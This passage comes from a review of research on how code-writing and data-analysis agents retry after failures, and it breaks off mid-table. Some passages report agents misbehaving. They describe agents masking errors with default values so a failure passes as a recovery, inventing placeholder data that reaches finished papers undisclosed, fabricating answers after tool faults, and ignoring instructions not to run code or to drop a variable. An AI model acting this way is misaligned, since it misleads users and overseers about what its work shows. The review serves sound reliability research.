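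*An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL* (2026) reports a similar result for agents that turn questions about a Chicago crime database into SQL database queries. Explicit rules in the prompt raised one agent's share of valid queries from 67.1% to 99.0%. Another agent's retry loop repaired all 160 queries that failed at first. With the rules in its prompt too, only 1.1% of its queries failed on the first pass, so the loop had little left to repair. In every configuration, valid queries still returned wrong results for four to six questions per run.

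Silent errors in Necula's study follow the same pattern. They made up a smaller share of the programs that ran in the retry conditions than with one attempt, but the counts suggest this was because the first attempts were better. Among first programs that ran, 21% gave a wrong result in the informed condition and 20% in the blind one. Among programs that ran only after a retry, the shares were 30% and 23%. Retrying after visible failures left the share of wrong results about the same, as the ceiling on correct results would suggest.

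An agent that may revise a program after a successful run can do better. In *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding*, Galiani, López and Sosa (2026) gave six models 40 statistical tasks in Stata, R and Python. The success rate was 84% when a model only wrote the code and 97% when it could also run the code, revise it and decide when to stop. The agents eliminated almost all failures to run or to return every result, and about half of the silent failures. Their runs cost 3.4 times as much as having a model only write the code. This comparison again combines feedback with additional attempts, so it cannot separate their effects.

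### An output contract with two gaps

Necula had already run the first three conditions once, the day before, with an output contract that left out two requirements. The scoring code required each entry in a ranking to store the country under the key `code`, but the contract never mentioned that key. A typical program wrote `{"geo": "RO", "value": ...}` for Romania, which satisfied the contract, but the scoring code marked it wrong. The contract also did not specify whether to give the unit as Eurostat's code, such as `CP_MEUR`, or in words, such as "million euro".

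| Condition | Correct, incomplete contract | Correct, complete contract |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 25.6% | 27.8% |
| Task and metadata | 44.4% | 51.1% |
| Metadata, informed retries | 53.3% | 76.7% |

The informed condition gained 23.4 points, about as much as the metadata card had contributed. The second experiment used newly written programs, so luck could explain part of the increase. Necula therefore also regraded the original answers with a rule that accepted the country code under any key. This raised the informed condition's score from 53.3% to 74.4% with no change to the programs, so most of the missing points had been correct answers in an unexpected format.

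The difference between informed retries and a single attempt was statistically significant under the complete contract but not under the incomplete one.

Error feedback could not have fixed this problem, because the harness checked each output against the same incomplete contract, found no errors and sent no message. Adding one sentence to the prompt would prevent it. Otherwise, in an unattended pipeline, the next program might look for `code`, not find it and crash, even though every figure in the table is correct.

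### Fresh programs and repairs from the same failures

Gu, Yu and Wen (2026), in *SAGE-Loop*, compared retry strategies by having each one continue from the same failures. Their system builds prediction models for tabular data. A language model writes candidate programs that calculate new columns or define a model, and the harness runs and scores them. They saved the first failed candidate, if any, from each of 192 runs on four datasets, which gave 125 failures.

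Three strategies then made up to two attempts to fix each failure. One requested a new program, and the other two sent the failed code back with either a generic failure notice or specific diagnostics. The model was GPT-4o mini at a temperature of 0.7. A failure counted as recovered when code from either attempt passed the execution and validity checks at the stage where the original had failed.

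| Strategy | Recovered within 2,000 tokens | Recovered within two attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh program | 64.0% | 82.4% |
| Failed code and generic notice | 41.6% | 64.0% |
| Failed code and specific diagnostics | 56.8% | 74.4% |

Specific diagnostics recovered 10.4 points more than the generic notice (interval 4.0 to 16.8). Both prompts contained the same failed code, so this is good evidence that the content of the message helped. But fresh programs did better than either kind of repair. They beat specific diagnostics by 8.0 points, though the interval ran from 16.8 points ahead to 0.8 behind, so the lead may be partly chance.

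The second, larger test used 240 failures, 40 from each of six other datasets, and allowed only one call to the same model. Gu and colleagues added a condition in which the feedback named only the exception type. They also gave the three repair prompts exactly the same number of input tokens, so that prompt length could not explain a difference in results.

Each cell in the table gives the number of executable candidates, followed by the number of test-qualified ones. A candidate was executable if it ran and gave valid output on both the development data and a test set held back until the end. It was test-qualified if its predictions were also about as good as those of a simple reference model. For classification, this meant an AUC at most 0.01 below the reference model's, where an AUC of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means a perfect ranking. For numerical predictions, it meant a typical error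 at most 2% larger than the reference model's.

| Dataset (40 failures each) | Fresh program | Generic notice | Exception type only | Specific diagnostics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 18 / 8 | 13 / 9 | 17 / 8 | 21 / 9 |
| Horse Colic | 20 / 16 | 21 / 10 | 20 / 13 | 26 / 14 |
| Mushroom | 21 / 21 | 19 / 19 | 18 / 18 | 19 / 19 |
| Ames Housing | 14 / 13 | 15 / 13 | 14 / 10 | 13 / 11 |
| Communities and Crime | 21 / 21 | 13 / 13 | 7 / 7 | 7 / 7 |
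| Metro Traffic | 30 / 29 | 18 / 18 | 18 / 18 | 27 / 27 |
| All 240 | 124 / 108 | 99 / 82 | 94 / 74 | 113 / 87 |

Specific diagnostics again got more programs to run than the generic notice did, by 5.8 points (interval 0.8 to 11.2). For test-qualified programs, the difference shrank to 2.1 points, with an interval that includes zero. The bare exception type gave lower totals than the generic notice. This is plausible because `ValueError` alone gives little information about what to change, but the gap is small, at five executable programs.

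Fresh programs had the highest totals on both measures. They led specific diagnostics by 8.8 points in test-qualified programs (interval 1.7 to 15.8). The paper's abstract compares the 113 executable programs from diagnostic repair with the 99 from generic repair but omits the 124 from fresh generation, so someone who read only the abstract would reasonably conclude that diagnostic repair was the best strategy.

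Results differed widely between datasets. On Communities and Crime, fresh generation produced 21 executable programs, while specific diagnostics produced seven, fewer than the generic notice. On Metro Traffic, specific diagnostics produced nine more executable programs than the generic notice. Without Communities and Crime, specific diagnostics would be slightly ahead of fresh generation in executable programs (106 to 103) but behind in test-qualified ones (80 to 87). Fresh generation's overall lead in executable programs therefore depends on one dataset, but it produced more test-qualified programs on five of the six datasets.

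The two measures differ because programs that ran were less often test-qualified after diagnostic repair (77%) than after fresh generation (87%). On the Horse Colic dataset, diagnostic repair produced six more executable programs than fresh generation but two fewer test-qualified ones, so checking only for crashes would have ranked the two strategies in the wrong order.

GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, and its replies were limited to 700 tokens. Newer models may make better use of an error message. The comparison between strategies is still cleaner than in the Eurostat experiment, because every strategy was tested on the same failures.

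### How a useful message can lose to a fresh start

A specific error message helps repair, yet a prompt without any message does better. These results are consistent because the two comparisons change different parts of the prompt. Specific and generic repair prompts differ only in the message, while a fresh-generation prompt leaves out both the message and the failed program.

In the first test by Gu and colleagues, fresh generation recovered 82.4% of failures. Adding the failed code and a generic notice lowered this by 18.4 points, to 64.0%. Replacing the generic notice with specific diagnostics raised recovery by 10.4 points, so the error message helped but only partly offset the drop. The failed code probably caused the drop, since Verma's smaller models also did worse when they saw their own failed program.

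The choice between repairing a program and generating a fresh one also depends on how often the model repeats the mistake. If a mistake turns up in one program out of five, a fresh program avoids it 80% of the time, and a repair has to succeed more often than that to be worthwhile. If the model writes `labor_force` 73% of the time, as in the earlier example at temperature 1, the chance that at least one of two fresh programs avoids the mistake is only 47%. A repair that uses a traceback pointing to the misspelled column should then succeed more often.

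Data-analysis agents can run into the same error repeatedly. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (Au, Acherjee and colleagues, 2026) examines AIDE and ML-Master, two agents that compete in prediction contests, both using GPT-5-mini. These agents develop many versions of a program in separate branches. When a version crashed, only the version built directly from it received the error, so other branches ran into the same bug. One common example was the argument `verbose_eval`, which the installed version of the LightGBM library no longer accepted. In AIDE's logs, 46% of bug encounters were repeats.

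The remedy was a shared list of errors. Each entry was a short line naming the failing call and, once a branch had found one, a working replacement. The harness added the list to the prompt for every new program, including those written from scratch, so a new program could benefit from an earlier failure without containing the failed code. With the same two hours of computing per run, repeated bugs in AIDE fell to 7.8% of encounters, and the share of programs that ran rose from 54.7% to 79.0%. All 90 AIDE runs produced a valid submission, compared with 73 before. The change also included a rule that abandoned a branch after a timeout, so the list may not account for all of the improvement.

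A message can also help for reasons unrelated to the failure that triggered it. Aphale and Singh (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, tested this on programs that control a simulated robot arm. Blind retries recovered 68.3% of the 252 initial failures within five attempts. Recovery rose to 85.3% when the harness added a short instruction matched to the type of failure, such as a reminder to grasp the object before lifting it. Neither type of retry prompt included the failed program.

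Prompts with advice written for a different type of failure on the same task recovered 86.1% of failures, and so did prompts that repeated one fixed instruction for each task. The instructions evidently worked as general advice about the task, which the model could have used before anything went wrong. In a separate test on 700 new scenes, a fixed prompt with this advice raised first-attempt success from 19.3% to 36.9%, although that prompt also changed the wording of the request.

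## Why the content of a retry prompt helps or harms

A retry prompt repeats the task and can add five other things. For the unemployment program that crashed on `labor_force`, they might look like this:

| Part of the prompt | Example |
|---|---|
| Failed program | The code that stopped at the division |
| Notice of failure | "Your program failed. Write a corrected version." |
| Diagnostics | `KeyError: 'labor_force'`, line 5 |
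| The model's own critique | "I assumed the American spelling of a column name." |
| General task guidance | "Print the column names before using them." |

A repair loop usually sends several of these parts together, so we can't tell from its success rate which of them helped. In 2026, several researchers added and removed the parts separately. Most used small models and short programming exercises, because tests can grade every program written for such exercises.

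### The failed program as an anchor

Verma gave the 378 problems of MBPP+, a version of MBPP with many more tests, to Qwen2.5-Coder models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). When a model failed a problem at first, it got up to eight retries with one of four prompts. The table shows the percentage of problems solved by the end.

| Parameters | First attempt only | Blind retries | Failed program and notice | Failed program and test output | Failed program, test output and written diagnosis |
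|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 56.6 | 74.9 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 68.8 |
| 3 billion | 59.8 | 77.8 | 70.9 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
| 7 billion | 70.9 | 82.0 | 80.2 | 81.0 | 82.8 |

For the two smaller models, blind retries beat prompts containing the failed program and a notice by 6 to 7 points, more than chance would explain. For the largest model, blind retries were statistically tied with the best prompt. They also used the fewest output tokens at every model size. For the smallest model, retries with test output gained 12.2 points over a single attempt, but blind retries gained 18.3, so anyone who compared the test-output retries only with a single attempt would have wrongly credited the feedback for the gain.

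Verma's explanation is that a model that sees its failed program anchors on it and tends to write nearly the same program again. Verma measured how similar each program was to the one before it. When the prompt included the failed program, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, depending on the model and the prompt, compared with 2% to 14% of blind retries.

A near copy of the failed program is sometimes right, as with the unemployment program, which needs only one extra letter. But a program that loads a 40-gigabyte file into a container with 5 GiB of memory needs a different design, and a near copy will run out of memory again. The harm from anchoring therefore depends on how good the failed program is. In Verma's results, including the failed program raised similarity by about the same amount at all three model sizes, but it harmed the 7-billion-parameter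 model's results much less.

Verma repeated the test with two DeepSeek-Coder models and with an uncompressed version of the smallest Qwen model. Across the six setups, the penalty for seeing the failed program had a correlation of 0.96 with first-attempt success. Part of that correlation is arithmetic, because a model that fails fewer problems has fewer retries that seeing the failed program could harm. The last column below corrects for this by dividing the penalty by the share of problems that failed at first, a calculation that is not in Verma's paper.

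| Model | First-attempt success | Penalty, in points of all problems | Penalty, as a share of failed problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 20.1% | 13.8 | 17% |
| Qwen 1.5B, uncompressed | 56.1% | 7.9 | 18% |
| Qwen 1.5B, compressed | 56.6% | 6.1 | 14% |
| Qwen 3B | 59.8% | 6.9 | 17% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 60.8% | 4.5 | 11% |
| Qwen 7B | 70.9% | 1.9 | 7% |

The correlation drops to about 0.6. The two best models still lose the least, so anchoring probably does less harm as first attempts improve, but six setups are too few to estimate how quickly that harm falls.

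To test whether a longer prompt alone distracts a small model, Verma added two solved programs for other problems to the prompt. Success did not change significantly, so the harm seems to come from the model's own failed attempt and not from extra code in general.

### How copying outweighs the error message

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured the same tendency in the probabilities that a model gives to its next words. The experiment covered six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Some items were calls to simulated software tools and others were MBPP programs with real error output. For each item, Gumaan took an action $a$ that fails in a context $C$ and compared the model's probability of writing $a$ before and after the context recorded the attempt and its error message $e$:

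$$G = \log \pi(a \mid C) - \log \pi(a \mid C, a, e).$$

Here $\pi$ is the model's probability. $G$ is positive when the error record makes the failed action less likely, as intended. $G$ was negative for all six models. On average, each token of the failed action became about 2.8 times as likely after the failure as before.

To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement $n$, which did not reveal whether the action had worked. This splits the change into two parts:

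$$-G = \big[\log \pi(a \mid C, a, n) - \log \pi(a \mid C)\big] + \big[\log \pi(a \mid C, a, e) - \log \pi(a \mid C, a, n)\big].$$

The first bracket is the effect of including the failed text in the prompt, which accounted for 83% of the damage. The second is the effect of marking that text as a failure. In program repair, the traceback pushed the models slightly away from the faulty code, but the pull towards copying it was several times stronger.

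Telling the model not to repeat the failed call did not help, perhaps because the call was still in the prompt. Replacing the call with a short description of what went wrong, which ordinary software generated from the error data, removed 76% of the effect. Deleting the whole record and starting again produced more exact repeats than any other method, because Gumaan's models always picked the most likely token and so wrote the same thing in the same context. Verma's blind retries avoided this by sampling at temperature 0.8.

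Gumaan made the failing actions by altering correct ones, so that every model got the same items. The failing actions were therefore not the models' own mistakes. The models were also all far smaller than those in most working agents.

### The notice of failure

Verma's prompts never contained the notice without the failed program. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, separated the two, using three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and 290 hard cases. In each case, none of eight earlier programs by the same model had passed the basic tests for the problem. The models made four new attempts with each prompt, and a program had to pass both the basic tests and a further set that no prompt included. İşcan recorded the hypotheses and analysis plan before generating the programs, but in the project's own version history rather than a public registry.

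| Added to the task description | Cases solved out of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (blind retry) | 26 |
| Notice of failure | 23 |
| Failed tests, without the program | 15 |
| Failed program and notice | 8 |
| Failed program, notice and generic advice | 11 |
| Failed program, notice and failed tests | 26 |

The notice alone made no detectable difference. Adding the failed program to the notice cut the number of solved cases from 23 to 8. The program also made the prompt almost three times as long, so İşcan does not attribute the drop to the code alone. But Verma's test with solved programs makes length a less likely cause.

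### Diagnostics

The two studies found different effects from including diagnostics. In Verma's experiment, real test output was 0 to 2.6 points better than the bare notice, and none of the differences was statistically significant. In İşcan's, retries solved 26 cases when the prompt included the failed tests and 11 when it had the same code and an equal number of generic bullet points, a significant difference. Specific diagnostics also beat a generic notice in the tabular-prediction experiment by Gu and colleagues.

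Even so, diagnostics only offset the harm done by including the failed program, bringing İşcan's models back to the level of blind retries. The models solved 20 cases only with blind retries, 20 only with the program and failed tests, and six with both. A harness that allows several retries might therefore gain by alternating between the two prompts, although two separate sets of blind retries would also solve somewhat different cases.

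Retries with diagnostics tended to succeed sooner than blind retries. Of the 26 cases solved with the program and failed tests, 17 were solved within the first two attempts, compared with 8 of 26 for blind retries. The counts are small and İşcan did not plan this comparison, but it suggests that diagnostics may help more when only one or two retries are allowed.

Showing the model its failed tests did not always work better than giving it generic advice. In a separate sample of 60 cases, one was solved only with the failed tests and three only with the generic advice. İşcan later ran 69 cases in which the model's best program already passed at least a third of the basic tests, a situation where feedback should help. Retries with the failed tests solved only one more case than retries with the generic advice.

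The best evidence for detailed feedback comes from *RECODE-H* (Miao, Zou and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven models on 102 tasks drawn from research papers in machine learning and computational science. Each task required the model to implement a method from a paper inside that paper's own code repository. After each failure, the model received feedback at one of five levels of detail. Every level allowed up to ten rounds, so extra attempts cannot explain the differences between levels. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

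| Feedback after each failed round | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of failure and execution log | 29.4 | 10.8 | 14.7 |
| Also a short description of the error | 45.1 | 26.5 | 24.5 |
| Also the reason for the error | 55.9 | 43.1 | 33.3 |
| Also how to correct it, in words | 63.7 | 49.0 | 33.3 |
| Also the correct code | 71.6 | 70.6 | 48.0 |

These effects are much larger than any in the small-model studies, and they come from better models. But another model, o4-mini, wrote the feedback after reading the correct implementation, which an unattended analysis pipeline does not have. Such a pipeline can offer only what is in the top row, and Miao and colleagues did not compare that row with blind retries.

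Whether feedback helps also depends on the kind of mistake. Syntax and runtime errors made up only 11% of GPT-5's errors. Another 84% came from misreading the paper or lacking knowledge that the task assumed, and a traceback would rarely contain the missing fact. Similarly, feedback solves the problem with Eurostat's filter codes when it supplies the code, but not when it only reports an empty table.

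Models also differ in how often they adopt feedback. GPT-5 adopted 80% of the short descriptions and 90% of the corrections that came with code, while Claude Sonnet 4's adoption rate fell as the feedback became more detailed. In almost every case where an error disappeared, the model had adopted the feedback.

### The model's own critique

Some harnesses ask the model to explain the failure before it tries again. In Verma's experiment, this reduced near-identical retries by roughly a third and did at least as well as the other two prompts that showed the failed program. This fits Arimbur's finding that a step-by-step diagnosis beat a minimal repair prompt, since all of Arimbur's repair prompts also contained the failed program. Compared with blind retries, however, the diagnosis did 6.1 points worse for the smallest model and 0.8 points better for the largest, and the latter difference was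 not statistically significant. The diagnosis also used 2.5 to 5.5 times as many output tokens.

A critique can do harm even when the prompt omits the failed program. In an early version of their robot-arm experiment, Aphale and Singh had the model criticise its failed program in up to six sentences and then write a new one from the critique alone. This recovered 56.0% of failures, compared with 70.6% for blind retries. In a later run, a prompt with the critique, the failed program and the execution log recovered only 25.0%.

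Jarmak (2026) argues in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that a critique adds no evidence about what went wrong, because it is a second inference from the same record. A model that misread the task can misread it again while explaining the failure, and its explanation then steers the next program. Olausson and colleagues found that GPT-4 often explained its own bugs inaccurately, so this risk is real. Newer models probably explain their bugs better, but even a correct explanation is useful only if it helps more than simply giving the model the error message.

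### General task guidance

Aphale and Singh's guidance came from a fixed table with no model involved. Their software sorted each failure into one of 14 types and looked up a few short instructions, such as calling the `lift` function after grasping the object. The model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, then wrote a new program without seeing the old one. In the robot-arm tests, these instructions worked better than blind retries, but instructions for a different type of failure worked just as well.

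Extra text in the retry prompt helped only if it was short and told the model something useful. Repeating rules that were already in the prompt recovered 61.1% of failures, against 68.3% for blind retries. In the early version of the experiment, a block combining the instructions for all relevant failure types scored 36.1 points below blind retries, and generic filler of the same length as the real guidance scored 29.8 points below. Showing the model its failed program and asking for an edit did even worse, recovering 21.4% of failures, against 85.3% when the model received the same guidance but wrote a new program. The edit prompt changed the request as well as adding the code, so anchoring on the failed code may not be the only cause.

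Since the guidance did not depend on the failure, Aphale and Singh could move it into the first prompt. On 700 new scenes, with up to six programs for each, they compared the results:

| Prompt | First program succeeds | Any of six succeeds | Tokens per solved scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance (blind retries) | 19.3% | 73.1% | 3,623 |
| Guidance matched to each failure | 19.3% | 89.6% | 2,578 |
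| Fixed guidance from the start | 36.9% | 92.4% | 2,087 |

Fixed guidance may have outperformed matched guidance in the middle column by chance. The first prompt with guidance also had a longer closing instruction and a header about an earlier failed attempt that never happened, so the guidance may not explain all of the increase to 36.9%.

Guidance that suits one task can be wrong for another. An instruction to grasp an object at its centre works for cubes, but in a task with a nut the gripper has to hold the rim. On that task, guided retries recovered 82.5% of failures, while blind retries recovered 97.5%. A simulator can at least detect that the nut is in the wrong place. But if a data pipeline had a fixed instruction to drop rows with missing values, it would finish normally even on a dataset where those rows matter, and the harness would accept the wrong total.

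### Whether a retry needs new evidence

Jarmak recommends allowing another attempt only when an observation from outside the model, such as a compiler message, a failed test or a tool's response, has changed the available evidence. The next prompt should identify the command that ran, the program version, the return code, the failed check and any limit the program hit, and include a pointer to the full log. The harness should extract these details mechanically, since a second model that summarises the log may leave out the decisive line.

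Blind retries are a counterexample to this rule. They give the model no new information, but they were the best or tied for best option in several of these experiments. They work because the check that decides whether to accept the new program still provides outside evidence. Jarmak's rule applies more strongly when a fault is persistent, such as a package missing from the sandbox.

External evidence can also mislead a model. Jarmak warns that a wrong expected value or an outdated test can push successive revisions further from a correct program. If a data provider has an outage, a model that receives the connection error as diagnostics may rewrite code that was already correct.

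Running code to get evidence also uses tokens and time. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested three coding agents on 200 real bugs from SWE-bench, both with free use of code execution and with instructions not to run project code. For the two commercial agents, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2, forbidding execution lowered the share of fixed bugs by an average of only 1.25 percentage points. Without execution, Claude Code used 56% to 62% fewer tokens and finished in about half the time.

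Claude Code sometimes ignored the instruction, so Lin and colleagues reran one set of 100 bugs with the test commands blocked. Claude Code fixed 63, compared with 67 when execution was unrestricted. With samples of this size, the real loss could still be several points, but the results do show that these agents don't depend on execution for most of their fixes.

The agents' own tests were often too weak to catch a wrong repair. Some bugs stayed unfixed whether or not the agent could execute code. When the agent ran tests on one of these bugs, the tests passed at least once in 81% of cases for Claude Code and in every case for Codex. The agent therefore received feedback that a wrong repair had worked, much as a script that computes a wrong unemployment rate can still finish with return code 0.

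Too much test output also did harm. The third agent, OpenCode with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, did best when limited to one test run, fixing 14% of the bugs in one set and 17% in another. With unlimited runs, it fixed 6% and 14%, and it more often ended without changing the code because test output had filled the limited space in its prompt.

Data analysis probably needs execution more than bug repair does. Galiani and colleagues found a clear gain from execution in statistical work. An agent repairing a bug can read the whole program and a description of the fault, but an agent analysing a table may have to run code to learn the column names, date format or missing-value codes. A good data schema narrows this difference by putting those facts in the first prompt.

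### Tests on stronger models

A model that rarely repeats its mistakes may not be harmed by reading its failed attempts. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* on 75 real bugs in Python projects, using gpt-5.4-mini and gpt-5.4, two OpenAI models from March 2026. They collected 181 failed attempts by gpt-5.4-mini and retried each one from the original code under five conditions.

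A plain retry fixed 29.8% of the failures. Four other prompts added a transcript of the failed attempt, a lesson the model wrote from that transcript, an automatic digest of the error output, or both the lesson and the digest. Their fix rates were 5.5 to 9.9 percentage points higher than the plain retry's, but none of the gains was statistically significant. All four differences were in the opposite direction from the results for small models, so any remaining anchoring did not outweigh the benefit of the added information.

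The lesson did no better than the transcript it came from, and it required an extra call to the model. It was 1.7 points worse for the smaller model and 3.5 points worse for the larger one, though both differences could be due to chance. The small-model studies also found no benefit from self-critique.

A follow-up included retries with only a notice of failure. For gpt-5.4-mini, retries with the transcript fixed 12.2 points more than retries with the notice (interval 4.2 to 20.0), which suggests that the transcript's content mattered. For gpt-5.4, the difference between transcript and notice was not significant, and retries with the notice alone were 7.1 points below plain retries.

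These figures may not fully apply to other harnesses, because even a plain retry had access to diagnostics. The first prompt contained the output of a failing test, and the agent could rerun the tests during a retry. Ye and colleagues also ran the projects' full test suites afterwards and found that retries given earlier test output more often broke something else, which reduced their apparent gains.

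*Escalate on Failure* (2026) tests a model running on a local computer that makes some fast attempts and then switches to a slower reasoning mode, either keeping the failed attempts in the conversation or starting a new one. In one configuration, two runs with a new conversation solved 222 and 219 exercises, and three runs that kept the failed attempts solved 215 to 217. The paper calls the benefit of a new conversation likely but modest. Claude Sonnet 5, a newer commercial model, did equally well with and without diagnostics in Necula's Eurostat experiment, but the experiment was too small to detect a moderate difference.

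### What could reconcile the results

Much of the disagreement disappears once the comparisons account for whether the prompt shows the old code. Diagnostics did better than a notice in several experiments that held the failed program constant. In the small-model studies, no prompt that showed the failed program clearly beat blind retries, and several did much worse. Some prompts without the program, such as generic filler, also did badly, so the old code is not the only cause of poor results. Seeing old code harms stronger models less, which would explain why Ye and colleagues found a possible benefit where Verma and İşcan found harm.

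Feedback also helps less when the model is strong. When Aphale and Singh gave a block-stacking task to a 32-billion-parameter model, guided and blind retries recovered the same 52 of 55 failures. If a strong model's first program failed by bad luck, its second usually works even without feedback, so feedback can help only with mistakes the model would otherwise repeat.

The type of error determines whether the message contains what the model needs. A `KeyError` with a list of the real column names contains enough to fix the mistake. A timeout message doesn't suggest a faster method, and no harness can supply the correct answer to an open question. This explains why detailed feedback more than doubled GPT-5's score in *RECODE-H*, where the feedback writer had read the solution, while test output added almost nothing for Verma's models.

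For an analysis harness, these results favour a short description of the failure without the failed program, at a temperature above zero where the service allows it:

```
An earlier program failed: column 'labor_force' does not exist.
Columns in labour.csv: region, unemployed, labour_force, population.
Write a complete new program.
```

Leaving out the code is not enough, since İşcan's models solved fewer cases with a list of failed tests than with nothing. The description must also contain a fact the model can use, which here is the list of columns. The shared error list that Au and colleagues added to their prediction agents worked this way. If the same line keeps appearing in the logs, it belongs in the first prompt, where it can prevent the failure.

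## Programs that run but return wrong or invented results

A retry prompt can't correct a silent error, because the harness doesn't send one when a program returns a wrong result without raising an error. An agent can also fabricate a result, meaning it states as fact something that neither the data nor the tool outputs support.

Checking the form of the output gives little protection against wrong values. *Argo-Bench* (2026) tests agents on large business datasets, and some of its tasks require a dashboard. Of the dashboard data sources that met the structural requirements, 66.9% scored zero for their values.

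### How a clean run produces a wrong answer

Some programs select the wrong rows or measure the wrong quantity. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives the example of a clinical program that selects patients by visit date instead of diagnosis date. One *Argo-Bench* task was to determine whether discount offers had paid off among members and non-members. Only three models produced the right table, and success depended on identifying who counted as a member when each offer went out.

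Units cause similar errors. The figures in `labour.csv` are in thousands, so a program that adds up the `unemployed` column and prints 120 people is wrong by a factor of 1,000. If the output contract requires a whole number of people, it won't catch this error, because 120 is a whole number.

A join, which matches the rows of two tables by a shared column, can count the same row several times. Suppose the user asks for the national unemployment rate and the number of job centres, which are in a second file:

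```
region,centre
North,Alder
North,Birch
North,Cedar
South,Dale
```

The model writes:

```python
regions = pd.read_csv("labour.csv")
centres = pd.read_csv("centres.csv")
df = regions.merge(centres, on="region")
rate = 100 * df["unemployed"].sum() / df["labour_force"].sum()
print(json.dumps({"rate": round(rate, 1), "centres": len(df)}))
```

The joined table has one row per job centre, so the North's figures appear three times:

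| region | unemployed | labour_force | centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 60 | 800 | Alder |
| North | 60 | 800 | Birch |
| North | 60 | 800 | Cedar |
| South | 60 | 1000 | Dale |

The correct rate is 120 divided by 1,800, or 6.7%. The program divides 240 by 3,400 and prints 7.1%. Both totals are about twice the correct values, but the program prints only their ratio, which looks normal. The number of job centres is correct. Calculating the rate before the join would avoid the error.

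Rows can also multiply when a pipeline runs repeatedly. *ArrivalBench* (2026) tests whether pipelines stay correct as new data arrive. Claude Sonnet 5's pipelines always passed on a single snapshot of the data. But they passed only 51.8% of the time on the hardest test of idempotency, which means that processing the same input again does not change the result.

A program can also hide a failure by catching the exception and using a default value:

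```python
try:
    unemployed = float(row["unemployed"])
except ValueError:
    unemployed = 0
```

If the file has a colon in place of the North's count, this code replaces the missing count with zero and calculates a national rate of 3.3%. A retry loop can cause this error. The harness sends back a `ValueError` with a request for a working program, and catching the exception is the quickest way to stop the crash. The harness then records the run as a successful recovery.

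When a whole file is missing, a program may create sample values and continue, as some did in the particle-physics trials. *BixBench3* (2026), a test of agents on computational biology, classifies such placeholder output as a separate type of failure. The invented values may then reach a finished document with no warning. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), a study of systems that run experiments and write papers about them, describes papers that did not disclose that the system had used only part of the data or had generated new data.

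Data leakage is a common error in prediction tasks. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) defines it as developing a model with information that would not be available for a real prediction. For example, a program may pick the 20 most useful of 5,000 columns using every row, and only then set some rows aside for testing. The test rows have already influenced the choice of columns, so the test score is too high. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) compared five kinds of leakage on identical splits of the data. Scores rose most when the program used the labels (the values to be predicted) or the test rows directly.

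Leakage makes results look better, so an agent that tries several models and keeps the one with the highest score will tend to keep one that leaks. SnipVote's *Agentic data science solutions often contain methodological failures* (2026) is a pair of machine-written summaries of an October 2026 study of 220 data-science tasks. According to the summaries, most of the agents' solutions had at least one methodological failure, such as leakage or improper validation, even with stronger models or more complex harnesses, and solutions with leakage tended to have higher reported accuracy. The summaries give no exact rates.

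In a long session, an agent can also lose track of earlier choices. If the user excludes the South in the third request and restores it in the ninth, the program written for the twentieth request may still leave it out. Accuracy tends to fall as these sessions go on. A harness can reduce the risk by keeping the current filters and definitions in a file and adding them to every prompt.

### Eighteen runs of one clinical analysis

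*Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026) shows several of these errors in one setting. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the public data from an earlier study of 7,802 eyes with a disease that damages central vision. They ran the agent 27 times, in three modes that ranged from a chat window to largely autonomous work on a computer. In nine runs it only proposed research questions, in nine it drafted and carried out an analysis plan, and in nine it carried out a plan that the researchers had written.

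Seventeen of the 18 analyses finished, and their estimates of the median time to each outcome were almost identical. But when the agent wrote its own plan, all six runs in two of the modes analysed 5,794 eyes instead of 5,978, because the program used a strict inequality (such as `<`) where the reference analysis used a non-strict one (such as `<=`).

Given the researchers' plan, the agent analyzed the right number of eyes in seven of the eight finished runs. But it repeatedly included the number of injections in the statistical model, even though the researchers had explained in the plan why it should be left out. This distorted the hazard ratio, which here measures how much faster patients reach good vision for every five extra letters they can read on the eye chart at the start. Four of the eight runs reported a ratio between 1.22 and 1.26, compared with the reference value of 1.43.

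One run split the patients' follow-up into 83,088 rows, where the reference analysis had 35,949. This raised its concordance, a measure of how well the model ranks patients, from 0.749 to 0.867, so the faulty model looked better than the correct one. The run also reversed the direction of another effect, and its written output confidently described the result as a paradox.

The agent's two best plans led to some of the worst analyses, but nine plans are too few to establish a pattern.

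The study covers one model and one dataset, which people had already cleaned. Several variables in the reference analysis violated an assumption of the statistical model, so matching that analysis shows only that the agent reproduced the published method. None of the programs in the original runs tested that assumption, but when the researchers later asked for such checks, the agent did them in 17 of 18 runs. A harness should therefore request these checks explicitly.

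### Fabrication after a tool fails

Faults in a file, database or web service can also lead to wrong answers. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, injected such faults. They wrote 30 tasks with known answers, each requiring two to seven tool calls on real files, small databases and a local web server. In each faulted run, one call failed in one of nine ways. Three of the faults were transient, disappearing on about half of the retries, and the other six were persistent. Every task could still be solved another way.

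Four agents completed 2,100 faulted runs. Claude Opus 5.5 graded each final answer as correct, fabricated or an honest failure. A fabricated answer stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact. In an honest failure, the agent reported that the data were unavailable or gave no result. Two other models graded a sample of the runs and agreed with each other on 94% of them.

| Agent | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
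|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% |
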